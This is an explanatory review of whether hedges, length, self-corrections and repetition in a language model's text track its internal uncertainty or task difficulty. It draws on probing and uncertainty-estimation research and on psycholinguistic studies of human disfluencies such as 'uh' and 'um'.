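# Can surface features of a language model's text reveal its internal difficulty or uncertainty?

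## What would it mean for text to reveal a model's uncertainty or difficulty?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Some of its answers are short and unqualified, while others contain "probably" and "I think", run to several paragraphs, or retract something partway through. A person who wrote the second way would often be unsure. Researchers have asked whether such visible features also track uncertainty in the model's computation or the difficulty of the problem. Most people who use or supervise a model see only its text, so the answer affects how far they can rely on it.

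Suppose someone asks a model whether the Danube or the Dnieper is longer, and it writes:

> I think it's probably the Dnieper. It rises in Russia and flows through Belarus and Ukraine to the Black Sea. Wait, the Danube crosses ten countries and is about 2,850 km long, against roughly 2,200 km for the Dnieper. So it's the Danube.

"I think" and "probably" are hedges, words or phrases that weaken a claim. The model might have used them because it gave two rivers nearly equal probability, or because they are common in its training text. The answer takes four sentences where one word would do, perhaps because the question needed several steps or because training rewarded full answers. "Wait" might mark the point where the Danube became more probable than the Dnieper, but the Danube could just as well have been more probable from the start. Hedges, length and self-correction are all surface features,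 meaning anything measurable in the text alone. So are repetition and register, the style of a text, such as formal or casual, calm or agitated. Choosing between these explanations takes evidence from outside the text about how the model produces it.

### From hidden states to words

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then draws one token, appends it, and runs the computation again. After "The longer river is the", a model might give "Danube" 0.6 and "Dnieper" 0.3, with the remaining 0.1 spread over all other tokens. If the software draws "Danube", the text doesn't show that the other tokens had a combined probability of 0.4.

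Before it arrives at those probabilities, the model passes every token position through a stack of layers. At each layer a position carries a long list of numbers, its hidden state. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, each layer adds two updates to the list it receives:

h(new) = h(old) + attention update + MLP update

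The attention update brings in information from other positions in the text, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) update transforms each position separately. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state, so it does a great deal of computation for each visible word.

Many models also write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before answering. They generate the trace token by token, as they do the answer, so hedges and reversals in the trace are surface features too, even though it can look like a view of the model's internal computation.

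Researchers read hidden states with a probe, a small classifier. They run the model on many questions, store the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, and label each one, for instance by whether the final answer was right. They then fit a weight for every number in the state:

reading = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w holds the weights, b is a constant, and σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. To test the probe, researchers check whether its readings match the labels on examples outside the training set. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) uses the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything, so the probe cannot use the answer's hedges or length.

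A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains information about a property, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues point out that a state can contain information from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and that a probe can succeed by detecting something that is only correlated with the property. One check is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and see how well it does. Another is to compare the probe with a text baseline, a predictor given only the words. Lugoloobi and colleagues use two, the length of the question and a model built on word frequencies. If a text baseline does as well as the probe, the hidden state has added nothing beyond what the words already provide. A failed probe is also inconclusive, since the information may be present in a form too complex for a simple probe to detect.

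### Measuring internal uncertainty

Internal uncertainty is how unsettled the model is between answers. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong et al., 2025) sorts methods for estimating it into five families. Two use the model's text, either a confidence number given on request or the hedging in its prose. The other three use token probabilities, internal states, or the agreement among repeated answers.

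The usual summary of a set of probabilities is Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

If a model has only two possible answers and gives each a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two options. The entropy falls to 0.47 bits when the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, to 0.08 bits when they are 0.99 and 0.01, and to zero when the model is certain. Next-token entropy is the same calculation applied to the probabilities of every token in the model's vocabulary at one position. Researchers then average it over the answer or take its highest value.

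A related measure uses only the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. Multiplying them gives the probability of the full answer, but that product shrinks as the answer grows, so long answers would look uncertain just because they are long. Tao and colleagues therefore take the geometric mean instead. Two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 have a product of 0.36 and a geometric mean of 0.6, so the uncertainty is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

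Sampling consistency can be measured without the model's probabilities, by asking it the same question many times and checking how much the answers agree. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) defines the confidence behind a claim as the share of sampled responses that do not contradict it, so a claim contradicted by three samples in ten has a confidence of 0.7. This method assumes that agreement indicates confidence, and *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) takes its title from that assumption.

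Semantic entropy applies the entropy formula to the meanings of sampled answers instead of their exact wording. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with one meaning, so a model split between them is not uncertain about anything that matters to the person asking. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) proposed sampling several answers, grouping those with the same meaning, adding the probabilities within each group, and taking the entropy over the groups. Two answers belong together when each implies the other in the context of the question, as judged by a smaller language model. Their example is the capital of France. If "Paris" has probability 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, there are three meanings and the entropy is 0.94 in natural logarithms. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome", the entropy over strings is still 0.94, but the two Paris answers form one group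 with probability 0.9, and semantic entropy drops to 0.33 (the same 0.47 bits as in the two-answer case).

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) includes a version of semantic entropy for models whose probabilities are not public. It groups sampled answers by meaning and counts the answers in each group. Three answers of "Danube" and two of "Dnieper", for example, give 0.97 bits. Deciding which answers belong together takes judgement. In one of the paper's examples, some answers gave a full date and others only the year. The method put them in separate groups and so registered uncertainty where there was arguably none.

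The remaining measure is a probe's output, and its meaning depends on the labels used to train the probe. A probe trained on right and wrong answers estimates the chance of success. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a probe trained on problems that people had annotated for difficulty, so its output estimates the difficulty people assigned.

These measures can disagree without any of them being faulty. If a model is certain of every token in a 200-token answer except the name of a river, where it is evenly split between two names, mean token entropy is 1/200, or 0.005 bits, while semantic entropy is one bit. The reason *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives for measuring uncertainty at the level of answers is that a model can be confident of each token and uncertain about the meaning of the whole. *Evaluating Escalation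 Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026), on when to pass a question from a small model to a larger one, describes the opposite case, in which every sample agrees, so semantic entropy is zero, but the model gives its own words low probability.

Some measures describe the question, and others describe a particular answer. If nine samples in ten are "Danube" and one is "Dnieper", semantic entropy is 0.47 bits whichever answer the user received, but the consistency score is 0.9 for "Danube" and 0.1 for "Dnieper". *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) addresses a different problem, which arises when a question has several right answers. A model asked to name any European capital could spread its samples over a dozen cities, giving high semantic entropy even though every answer was right.

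There is no single authoritative measure of a model's uncertainty against which to check a hedge. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, observe that most current uncertainty scores for language models are heuristic, meaning that researchers validate them by their correlation with errors rather than deriving them as estimates of a defined quantity. A claim that hedging "reflects uncertainty" is therefore incomplete without a specified measure of uncertainty.

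### Three senses of difficulty

"Difficulty" is just as imprecise. It can mean how hard people find a problem. For this, Lugoloobi and colleagues use scores from item response theory, a method from educational testing that infers each question's difficulty from the results of many test-takers. The scores run from 0 to 1 and come from secondary-school students who sat a mathematics competition.

Difficulty can also mean how often a given model fails. If a model solves a problem in 15 of 50 attempts, its estimated success rate is 0.3. This rate depends on the model and its settings as well as the problem, and it changes with what counts as success. If one right answer among five independent attempts is enough, the model passes with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. If the most common of the five answers must be right, the probability also depends on whether the model's errors are spread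 across different wrong answers or concentrated on one.

Difficulty can also mean how much computation a problem needs. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) defines a problem's token complexity as the minimum number of tokens a model must write to solve it. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) derives theoretical lower bounds on this number for tasks such as deciding whether one point in a network is reachable from another. The number of tokens a model actually writes is a surface feature, and it can differ from the number the problem needs. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) examines whether the two are correlated, using models on mazes.

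A question can be difficult in one of these senses but not in another. If a model never learned where a minor official was born, it will get the question wrong nearly every time and more computation won't help, but a local historian will find the question easy. Difficulty in any of these senses is also different from uncertainty, since a model can give the same wrong answer to a hard problem in every sample.

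### Three links that need separate evidence

"The text reveals uncertainty" can stand for three different claims.

Text could reveal a model's internal state if hedges appear more often when the model's probabilities are spread out. This relationship doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. Eikema and colleagues compare how decisive a claim sounds with how consistently the model's samples support it. By that standard, a wrong answer hedged with "possibly" passes if the samples disagree, and a correct answer stated with certainty fails if other samples contradict it.

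A model's internal uncertainty can help identify some wrong answers but not others. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next, from consistent ones, such as a popular misconception absorbed in training. In their example of an arbitrary error, a model given identical instructions names the target of the drug sotorasib correctly on one run and incorrectly on another. Semantic entropy can catch this kind of error but not a misconception that the model repeats every time, because it detects "uncertainty, not incorrectness" (*The Confidence Manifold*, 2026).

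The property a probe detects may also be only loosely related to the outcome. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) insert a wrong intermediate result into a chain of arithmetic and train a probe to detect it. They separately score how well the same reading distinguishes chains that end in a wrong answer from those that recover.

The link from **text to correctness** is the easiest to test, because it takes only the text and an answer key. For example, we can check whether answers with more hedges are wrong more often. But a feature such as hedging can be a useful warning of errors without revealing anything about the model's internal state. Suppose that long sums lead both to more errors and to more cautious phrasing, because cautious phrasing accompanies long sums in the training text. Hedges would then predict errors even if, for any given sum, they had no connection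 with the state of the computation. The risk is clear in a benchmark that Pishehvar and colleagues built, where difficulty is the number of digits times the number of operations. A simple pattern-matching rule can calculate that from the question without using a model.

The third link also can't be inferred from the other two, so it has to be measured directly. If hedging correlates at 0.5 with internal uncertainty, and internal uncertainty correlates at 0.5 with error, the correlation between hedging and error can still be anywhere from −0.5 to 1.

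### Scoring a signal

The standard measure of how well a feature separates wrong answers from right ones is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the feature ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A score below 0.5 means the feature tends to rank right answers as more suspect than wrong ones.

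Take five answers and count the hedges per sentence in each. The two wrong answers have rates of 0.30 and 0.10, the three right ones 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20. That makes six pairs of one wrong and one right answer:

| | Right, 0.05 | Right, 0.10 | Right, 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong, 0.30** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Wrong, 0.10** | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The total is 4.5 out of 6, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. AUROC uses only the order of the rates, so multiplying every rate by ten would not change it. The choice of questions also affects it, because a feature can score well on a mix of easy and hard problems just by telling the easy ones from the hard ones.

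Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model states 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time. A common measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size. If a model gives ten answers at 0.9 confidence and ten at 0.6, and gets six right in each group, the gaps are 0.3 and 0, so the error is 0.15. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use "calibration" only for this comparison with correctness, and "association" for how much stated and internal confidence rise and fall together.

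A confidence measure can have a good AUROC but poor calibration, or good calibration but a poor AUROC. A model that states 70% on every question and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet its AUROC is 0.5 because right and wrong answers get the same number. A model that states 99% on every right answer and 98% on every wrong one has an AUROC of 1 but is badly calibrated. Calibration is harder to assess for hedges because words like "probably" are not numbers. To compare wording with probability, Eikema and colleagues use a scale from research on how people interpret such words, on which "possible" covers 0.40 to 0.55 and "very likely" covers 0.80 to 0.90. A count of hedges has no such scale, so it can rank answers by how likely they are to be wrong but cannot by itself give the probability that a particular answer is wrong.

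## What do hesitations and hedges reveal about human speakers?

People often read "um, I think" as a sign of doubt because it often is one when a person says it. Psychologists have studied when that inference holds since at least the 1950s. They study disfluencies, which are breaks in fluent speech such as fillers ("uh" or "um"), silent pauses, repeated words and restarts. *Variation isn't that hard* (Gardner, Uffing and colleagues, 2021) reviews research finding that about 6% of the words in spontaneous speech are disfluent. Psychologists can also ask speakers how sure they felt and then test their memory, so the human studies measure the cue, the inner state and whether the answer was right separately.

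### The feeling of knowing

Someone who can't recall a name often still senses whether it is in memory. Psychologists call this the feeling of knowing. Smith and Clark (1993) asked 25 students 40 factual questions each in one-to-one conversation. Every correct answer was a single word, so the students had no sentence to plan and spent most of any delay searching memory. Afterwards they rated their feeling of knowing for each question and took a recognition test. When the feeling was weaker, answers took longer and more often came with a filler, a rising intonation or a hedge such as "I guess".

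The students took much longer to answer when they said "um" than when they said "uh" or used no filler. One student, asked which sport has the Stanley Cup, was silent for 1.4 seconds, said "um", waited another second and said "hockey". *Using uh and um in spontaneous speaking* (Clark and Fox Tree, 2002) gives the average times from the end of a question to the final answer as 2.23 seconds with no filler, 2.65 with "uh" and 8.83 with "um". The students said "um" before they had found the answer, so they must have had some idea of how long the search would take. "Uh" was a much weaker cue, because answers with it took only 0.4 seconds longer than answers with no filler.

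In *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, Brennan and Williams (1995) repeated the study and then played the recorded replies to listeners, who judged whether each speaker knew the answer. Slow answers and rising intonation lowered the listeners' ratings. When the reply was a non-answer such as "I don't know", a longer wait raised their ratings, presumably because a person who searches for a while before giving up seems more likely to have the answer in memory. In a further experiment, they edited the recordings so that replies came after either one second or five. The pauses still had these effects, so the listeners weren't just responding to something else in the speaker's voice. Filling the pause with "uh" or "um" strengthened both effects, and it made no difference which filler the speaker used.

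The same five-second pause therefore suggests less knowledge when it comes before an answer and more when it comes before an "I don't know". A researcher who counted pauses without separating the two kinds of reply would mix opposite effects and could easily find no overall relationship.

Speakers also show their feeling of knowing through visual cues, which transcripts omit. Swerts, Krahmer and colleagues, in *Audiovisual cues to uncertainty*, filmed people answering factual questions and found that this feeling correlated with both visual and verbal features of their replies.

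But Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) describe the standard finding that when people can't recall an answer, their feeling of knowing predicts later recognition better than chance, but far from perfectly. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, explains both the success and the limits. In Koriat's model, the feeling comes from how much related information turns up when people try to retrieve the answer, whether or not that information is correct, and not from an internal monitor that detects whether the answer is in memory. Someone who half-remembers several wrong facts about a composer could therefore feel as sure of knowing the name as someone who half-remembers several right ones.

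In *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?* (1992), Reder and Ritter report something similar at an even earlier stage. They trained people on multiplication problems such as 23 × 27. Before answering each problem, participants quickly judged whether they could recall the answer or would have to work it out. Their judgements depended on how familiar the terms of the problem were, not on whether they knew the answer. A hesitation can therefore match a speaker's feeling exactly and still mislead a listener about what the speaker knows. Likewise, a model's hedge can match its internal uncertainty without predicting its errors.

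### Symptom, signal or word

Psychologists disagree about why people say "uh" and "um". Levelt (1989) treated "uh" as an automatic symptom of trouble in speaking, with no meaning of its own. Maclay and Osgood (1959) thought fillers were signals, more like clearing one's throat than speaking, that people use to stop others from interrupting. Clark and Fox Tree argue that "uh" and "um" are ordinary English words that announce an expected delay, minor for "uh" and major for "um", and that listeners infer the rest, including any doubt, from context. The disagreement affects how well fillers serve as evidence of difficulty, because an automatic symptom should appear whenever its cause does, whereas speakers can leave out a word or use it when they have no trouble.

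Clark and Fox Tree relied mainly on the London–Lund corpus, 170,000 words of conversation among British adults. Most of the speakers didn't know they were being recorded, and the analysis excluded those who did. A further delay followed "um" 61% of the time and "uh" 29%. They also checked how many of about 19,200 silent pauses had a filler just before them. Among pauses that interrupted a phrase, the share with "um" before them rose from 4.2% for short pauses to 21.1% for the longest, and the share with "uh" rose from 4.3% to 9.6%.

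This is good evidence that speakers anticipate their delays, but they often give no warning. About 69% of even the longest pauses within phrases, and about 94% of those between phrases, had no filler before them, so fluent speech was poor evidence that no difficulty was coming.

O'Connell and Kowal (2005) challenged the account with acoustic measurements of six media interviews with Hillary Clinton. Most of the fillers had no silence after them. The silences after "um" were too short to count as major delays, and their lengths overlapped almost entirely with those after "uh", so a listener could not have predicted the delay from the filler. O'Connell and Kowal attributed much of the disagreement to method, since trained coders had judged the London–Lund pauses, while they had measured theirs with sound-analysis software.

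Liberman (2014), in *Um, there's timing information in Switchboard?*, repeated the comparison on a collection of American telephone conversations with about 100 times as many fillers. Silence followed 74% of the 21,076 uses of "um" and 49% of the 68,991 uses of "uh", which fits the idea that "um" goes with more delay. But to Liberman's surprise, the silences that did follow were almost the same length after either filler.

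In their reply, *On thee-yuh fillers uh and um*, Clark and Fox Tree point out that their claim was about delays, and that a filler is itself a delay even with no silence after it. "Um" also takes longer to say, with a median of 417 milliseconds against 286 for "uh" in Liberman's data. They reanalysed the Clinton interviews and found an average silence of 340 milliseconds after "uh" and 420 after "um", a statistically significant difference. They add that a one-second silence is disruptive within a clause but almost unnoticed between clauses, and that Liberman had not separated the two cases.

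The 80-millisecond difference is too small to help a listener much. If the two groups of pauses were similar in size and had roughly bell-shaped distributions, the published test result implies an AUROC of about 0.6, so the silence after "um" would be the longer of a random pair about three times in five. Both sides can be right, because a difference can be reliable across hundreds of pauses and still be little help in predicting any one of them. The difference in how often any silence follows is more useful, at 74% against 49%.

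Stronger evidence that fillers are not purely a symptom of trouble comes from cases where speakers use fewer of them without having less trouble. Clark and Fox Tree cite a study of lecturers at Columbia University, who produced 3.23 fillers a minute while lecturing and 5.18 in interviews, although they paused more in the lectures. In another experiment, people produced 8.98 fillers a minute when speaking freely and 2.06 when speaking in time to a metronome, at the same overall rate of speech and with the same range of vocabulary. Clark and Fox Tree suggest that people keeping time with a metronome don't need to account for their delays. People also produced fewer fillers the drunker they got. Recorded US inaugural addresses between 1940 and 1996 contain no "uh" or "um", but this is weaker evidence because presidents prepare those speeches in advance.

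Clark and Fox Tree also argue from pronunciation. Speakers often join "uh" to the word before it, so that "the" plus "uh" becomes "thee-yuh". A speaker who had already begun to say "thuh" could not produce "thee-yuh" by adding "uh", so the speaker must have planned the two words together.

Finlayson and Corley (2012), whose abstract Liberman quotes, found that people were no more disfluent in dialogue than in monologue and produced the same mix of disfluencies in both. This counts against the view that disfluencies are messages to a listener. Corley and Stewart (2008) had argued that listeners are very sensitive to hesitation but that there is little evidence speakers produce it on purpose. Clark and Fox Tree reply that experiments on listeners can't settle whether it is deliberate, because a listener can learn from a symptom as easily as from a word. This is fair, and it applies equally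 to Brennan and Williams's listeners. Some fillers fit none of the accounts. *Fluent "disfluencies" again* describes an "uh" from a press briefing that lasted 180 milliseconds, came at the start of a phrase and had no pause after it. It didn't cover a sizeable delay or keep anyone from interrupting.

Whether fillers are words remains open, but the lecture and metronome results are hard to explain if fillers are wholly automatic. Speakers have at least some control over them, and how many they use depends on the situation as well as on how much trouble they are having.

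### Which difficulties produce which disfluencies

Levelt's model of speech has three broad stages: deciding what to say, finding the words and grammar for it, and pronouncing the result. Experimenters try to make one stage harder while keeping the others the same. *Can object identification difficulty be predicted based on disfluencies and eye-movements* describes the network task, in which a participant sees a route through a set of pictures and describes it so that a listener can fill in a blank copy. If some pictures have several common names, as a sofa does, choosing the word becomes harder but recognizing the object does not. In the studies Gardner and colleagues review, speakers became more disfluent as the number of possible words grew.

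The type of disfluency can partly indicate the stage at which the trouble arose. In some experiments, speakers who were slow to recognize a picture drew out more syllables, while pictures with many names led to more pauses and self-corrections. Fraundorf and Watson (2014), in *Alice's adventures in um-derland*, had people tell stories and coded their fillers, silent pauses and repeated words. Speakers mostly repeated words when they were already partway through the difficult material and had something to repeat, whereas fillers and silent pauses were most common while they were still planning it. Fillers were associated only with conceptual difficulty, meaning trouble deciding what to say.

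Self-correction may depend as much on when a speaker starts talking as on difficulty. According to *The PDC framework applied to prosody and disfluency*, a speaker who starts with the first thing that comes to mind may have to start again, as in "the trunk—uh put the beer in the trunk". A speaker who waits for the rest of the sentence will tend to pause, say "um" or repeat a word. Two speakers could therefore face the same difficulty, but only the one who started too soon would self-correct aloud.

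People can also be disfluent without making mistakes. When they name a picture, words with related meanings can compete with the right one, an effect known as semantic interference. In *Semantic interference affects speech production by increasing disfluencies, not errors*, this competition made speakers more disfluent but didn't make them wrong more often. They may have used the extra time to settle on the right word. If so, hesitation would show that the task was hard for them without predicting that they would fail.

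Gardner and colleagues report that speakers are also more disfluent under greater mental load, for example when sentences are longer or more complex, the topic is unfamiliar, the task is more demanding or the words are rare. Disfluency depends on the speaker's abilities too. Sokolov and Logan, in *Disambiguating Disfluencies*, related several disfluencies to working memory, the ability to hold and use information over a short period, and found the closest relationship for "um". In *Predicting Fluency With Language Proficiency, Working Memory, and Directionality in Simultaneous Interpreting*, interpreters with lower working memory and weaker language skills interrupted themselves more often. The two factors together accounted for about 37% of the variation between interpreters, though the sample was only 22. The same sentence can therefore be harder for one speaker than for another, and an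 interruption may reflect the interpreter's abilities more than the difficulty of the speech.

Gardner and colleagues tested whether choosing between grammatical forms makes speech harder to produce. English speakers can say "give Anna an award" or "give an award to Anna", for example, and as many as ten factors influence which they choose, including the length of each phrase and whether it is a pronoun. The researchers took 7,161 turns by 34 young women in American telephone conversations and found 6,268 places where the speaker could have used a different grammatical form, covering 20 kinds of choice. They then compared turns that contained at least one choice with turns that had none, controlling for the length of the turn, the length of the words and the speed of speech.

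Speakers were no more likely to say "uh" or "um" in turns with a grammatical choice, and their silences showed no sign of extra difficulty. The estimate for fillers was slightly negative. Its standard error implies a 95% range from a 20% fall in the odds of a filler to a 4% rise, so any added difficulty must be small. By comparison, a turn 3.3 seconds longer than average had about 2.7 times the odds of containing a filler. Three kinds of choice, including the one between "not any" and "no", were associated with fewer fillers.

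A speaker choosing between "give Anna an award" and "give an award to Anna" resembles a model choosing between "Paris" and "It's Paris", because in both cases only the wording is unsettled. Human speakers seem to make many such choices easily, so hesitation does not simply track the number of options available. The comparison works less well for single words, because people do hesitate when naming pictures that have several acceptable names. No worked-out theory predicts which choices are difficult. According to *Can object identification difficulty be predicted based on disfluencies and eye-movements*, the influential models of speech production simulate errors and reaction times, but none simulates disfluencies or explains the mechanism behind them.

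### What survives in writing

Clark and Fox Tree open their paper with an answer from a British academic they call Reynard. In a tidy version, Reynard reports that Mallet said "he felt it would be a good thing if Oscar went". His actual answer included "Mallet said Mallet was uh said something about uh", a repeated "if" and several pauses. Someone writing the same answer would normally leave only the tidy sentence. Written records of speech also tend to omit hesitations and restarts. For example, the published transcript of the press briefing with the 180-millisecond "uh" left out all the fillers.

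Delay and intonation were the most informative cues in the question-answering experiments, but ordinary text preserves almost nothing of either. (Researchers have also compared human response time with the length of models' reasoning traces.) Hedges such as "I guess" do survive in writing, as do self-corrections if the writer leaves them in. But because writers can edit, a restart in a finished letter shows only that the writer wanted it there, whereas a spoken restart may show that the speaker changed course at that moment. Hedges can also be ambiguous, since a colleague who writes "this may be a mistake" could be in doubt or could be certain and polite.

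When people write "um", it is rarely because they are stuck. Clark and Fox Tree observe that experienced users of email and online chat use it often and deliberately. A commenter on Liberman's post quoted a text chat in which someone wrote that driving lessons in China might be "more, um, intensive" than in America. The writer used "um" to mark an understatement, not to search for a word. Another commenter replied that this use only imitates real hesitation, and that nobody would write "um" where people actually get stuck.

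Written convention may also make fillers seem more closely tied to doubt than they are. The *American Heritage Dictionary* defines "uh" as a word that expresses hesitation or uncertainty. According to Clark and Fox Tree, such definitions come entirely from written sources, in which novelists and playwrights try to imitate conversation. In recorded conversation, the two researchers found that people used "uh" for almost every kind of delay, including when deciding what to order from a drinks tray.

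Researchers can still try to estimate mental effort from the words alone, but they need to check those estimates against other evidence. Gardner and colleagues used the average length of a speaker's words as a measure of complexity, assuming that longer words express more complex ideas. Turns with longer words were less likely to contain a filler, although the two should have risen together if both measured difficulty. An increase of about half a letter in average word length went with a drop of more than a third in the odds of a filler. The researchers call the result somewhat counter-intuitive and note that the direction of cause is unclear. Speakers who are struggling may choose shorter words, or word length may be a poor measure of complexity, and the transcripts alone can't show which explanation is right.

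### What a reader of cues has to allow for

People differ widely in how often they use fillers. Among the 65 London–Lund speakers who produced more than 1,000 words each, the rate ranged from 1.2 to 88.5 fillers per 1,000 words, with a median of 17.3. One "um" in a 100-word answer would be about eight times the usual rate for the speaker who used fillers least, and about a ninth of the usual rate for the speaker who used them most. A listener who didn't know the two speakers' usual rates would treat their answers alike, even though those rates support opposite conclusions.

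It is therefore better to compare speakers with their own usual behaviour than with one another. Gardner and colleagues did this by estimating a separate baseline for each of the 34 women. They also chose speakers of similar age from one region, because earlier work had found that filler use varies with sex, age and place.

The baseline has to come from a similar setting as well. In *To 'errrr' is human*, Shriberg compared several collections of spontaneous American speech and found that disfluency depended on the task and surroundings. Research reviewed in *Disfluencies in Public and Private Speech* also found that people are more disfluent when talking to other people than to computers. The Columbia lecturers would seem more confident in a lecture than in an interview if judged by how many fillers they used, but less confident if judged by the length of their pauses.

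Researchers can test whether a cue is a symptom or a signal by holding the difficulty constant and changing the speaker's reasons for showing it. In the metronome experiment, which comes close to this, fillers fell by about three quarters while the rate of pausing stayed the same. The distinction affects how far to trust the cue. A signal can be very informative when the speaker wants to help, as the students' "um" was when it came before a long search. But the same speaker can suppress it when admitting difficulty would be embarrassing, which is why public speaking courses teach people to avoid it. For some cues the distinction is hard to draw. *Speaker-Versus Listener-Oriented Disfluency* reviews the evidence on repeated words and leaves open whether speakers repeat themselves for their own benefit or for the listener's.

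A single cue can also have many causes. Clark and Fox Tree collected 16 interpretations of "uh" and "um" from earlier research and their own examples, including searching for a word, being in doubt, being polite and starting a new topic or clause. Listeners also draw many inferences from disfluencies. *The Role of Fillers* (2010) cites experiments in which a disfluency led listeners to expect a change of topic, or a mention of something unfamiliar or hard to name. In others, it affected how certain, honest or comfortable with the topic the speaker seemed.

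Some of these meanings are opposites. A speaker may say "uh" to keep the turn in the middle of an answer or to get help from the listener. In one London–Lund conversation, an applicant, Helen, says that she now has to see "the u:h", and stops. She doesn't know whom she is due to see, and George, who has just interviewed her, finishes the sentence by naming the Tutor to Women Students. Schegloff argues in *Some other uhms* that what a piece of talk does depends on where it comes as well as what it consists of, so it is a mistake to begin by asking what "uh" means. A count of fillers per 1,000 words would not distinguish Helen's request for help from another speaker's attempt to keep talking.

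## Why would a model's text carry traces of its internal state?

Delay was one of the most informative cues in the studies of human speakers, but a standard language model cannot pause before a difficult word. Most language models are transformers. According to *Visual Enhanced Depth Scaling for Multimodal Latent Reasoning* (2026), a transformer puts every token through the same number of layers. Llama-3.1-8B runs all 32 of its layers to produce "Danube", whether the question is easy or hard. The software then draws a token, whether one candidate has nearly all the probability or hundreds share it. The model is also under no time pressure, since nobody will take its turn if it is slow.

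If a problem needs more computation than one pass provides, a standard model can get it only by writing more tokens. *Reflection Pretraining Enables Token-Level Self-Correction in Biological Sequence Models* (2025) describes written reasoning as a substitute for the depth that the network lacks. Ten tokens of reasoning give Llama-3.1-8B ten passes, or 320 layers in total, and each pass can use the tokens written before it. Even meaningless tokens can provide extra passes. *Mixture-of-Recursions* (2025) reviews methods that insert a special "pause" token or filler punctuation before the answer for this purpose. The designers fix the number of these fillers in advance, so it doesn't indicate how hard the question is.

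Looped models, which run the same stack of layers several times before writing a token, are an exception. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes one designed to use more loops on hard inputs than on easy ones. In *Think-at-Hard* (2025), a small added network decides after each loop whether to run another or write the token. Such a model can take longer to produce a token, but the delay doesn't appear in its text. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) notes that the extra loops can replace longer reasoning traces, which would leave readers less text to judge from.

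In a standard model, uncertainty can affect the text only by changing which tokens the model writes or how many. The change could be a symptom, when output breaks down because the model has no good continuation, or a learned convention, if the model has picked up the human habit of hedging when unsure. These two possibilities resemble the dispute over whether "um" is a symptom or a signal. Later training that rewards or penalizes hedges can then add or remove them regardless of the model's state.

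### Symptoms

When a model has no good way to continue, its next-token probabilities may spread across many tokens. If the software always picks the most probable token, a slight advantage for words already in the text could start a repetition. If it draws at random according to the probabilities, it will pick improbable tokens more often, and the model may build a fluent but false sentence around one.

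*From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) treats repetition, degenerate text (such as reworded earlier statements) and invented facts as fallbacks that models use when they lack knowledge. In the main test, the researchers asked models for 25 answers to each of 95 trivia questions that had at most 15. One prompt asked for 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have five. The researchers labelled each item in a model's list as correct, invented or repeated.

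Larger Pythia models gave more correct answers, but they also invented more and repeated themselves less. A single Pythia model changed the same way during training. It mostly repeated itself after its first few billion tokens, and later it produced more correct and more invented items. Training models to follow instructions generally had the same effect, and so did drawing tokens more randomly. When models were asked about people who don't exist, the share of invented items rose from about 15% in those with under a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones, and none of the models declined to answer.

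Within a list, models usually gave correct answers first, then inventions, then repetitions. The scoring guarantees part of this order, because an item counts as a repetition only after it has appeared, but it doesn't require correct items to come before invented ones. The difference between small and large models also remained when Ivgi and colleagues removed the number 25 from the prompt. As the Pythia models grew, average repetitions fell from 16.4 to 9.7 and inventions rose from 2.9 to 6.2.

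The study created uncertainty through its choice of questions and did not measure it inside the models. According to the study, the uncertainty may not be visible in the token probabilities, because a fallback can make particular tokens highly probable once it begins. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that supports this for repetition. After a model had repeated a sentence once, the probability of another repetition rose almost steadily before levelling off at a high value. A loop could therefore start when the model is uncertain and continue with next-token entropy close to zero.

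Loops also depend on what a model was trained to write. According to *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), looping became less severe as models and their training data improved, then returned with reasoning models, whose training text includes a lot of backtracking and reflection. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) adds that the new loops repeat meaningful steps of an argument, so methods based on matching repeated strings of words miss them.

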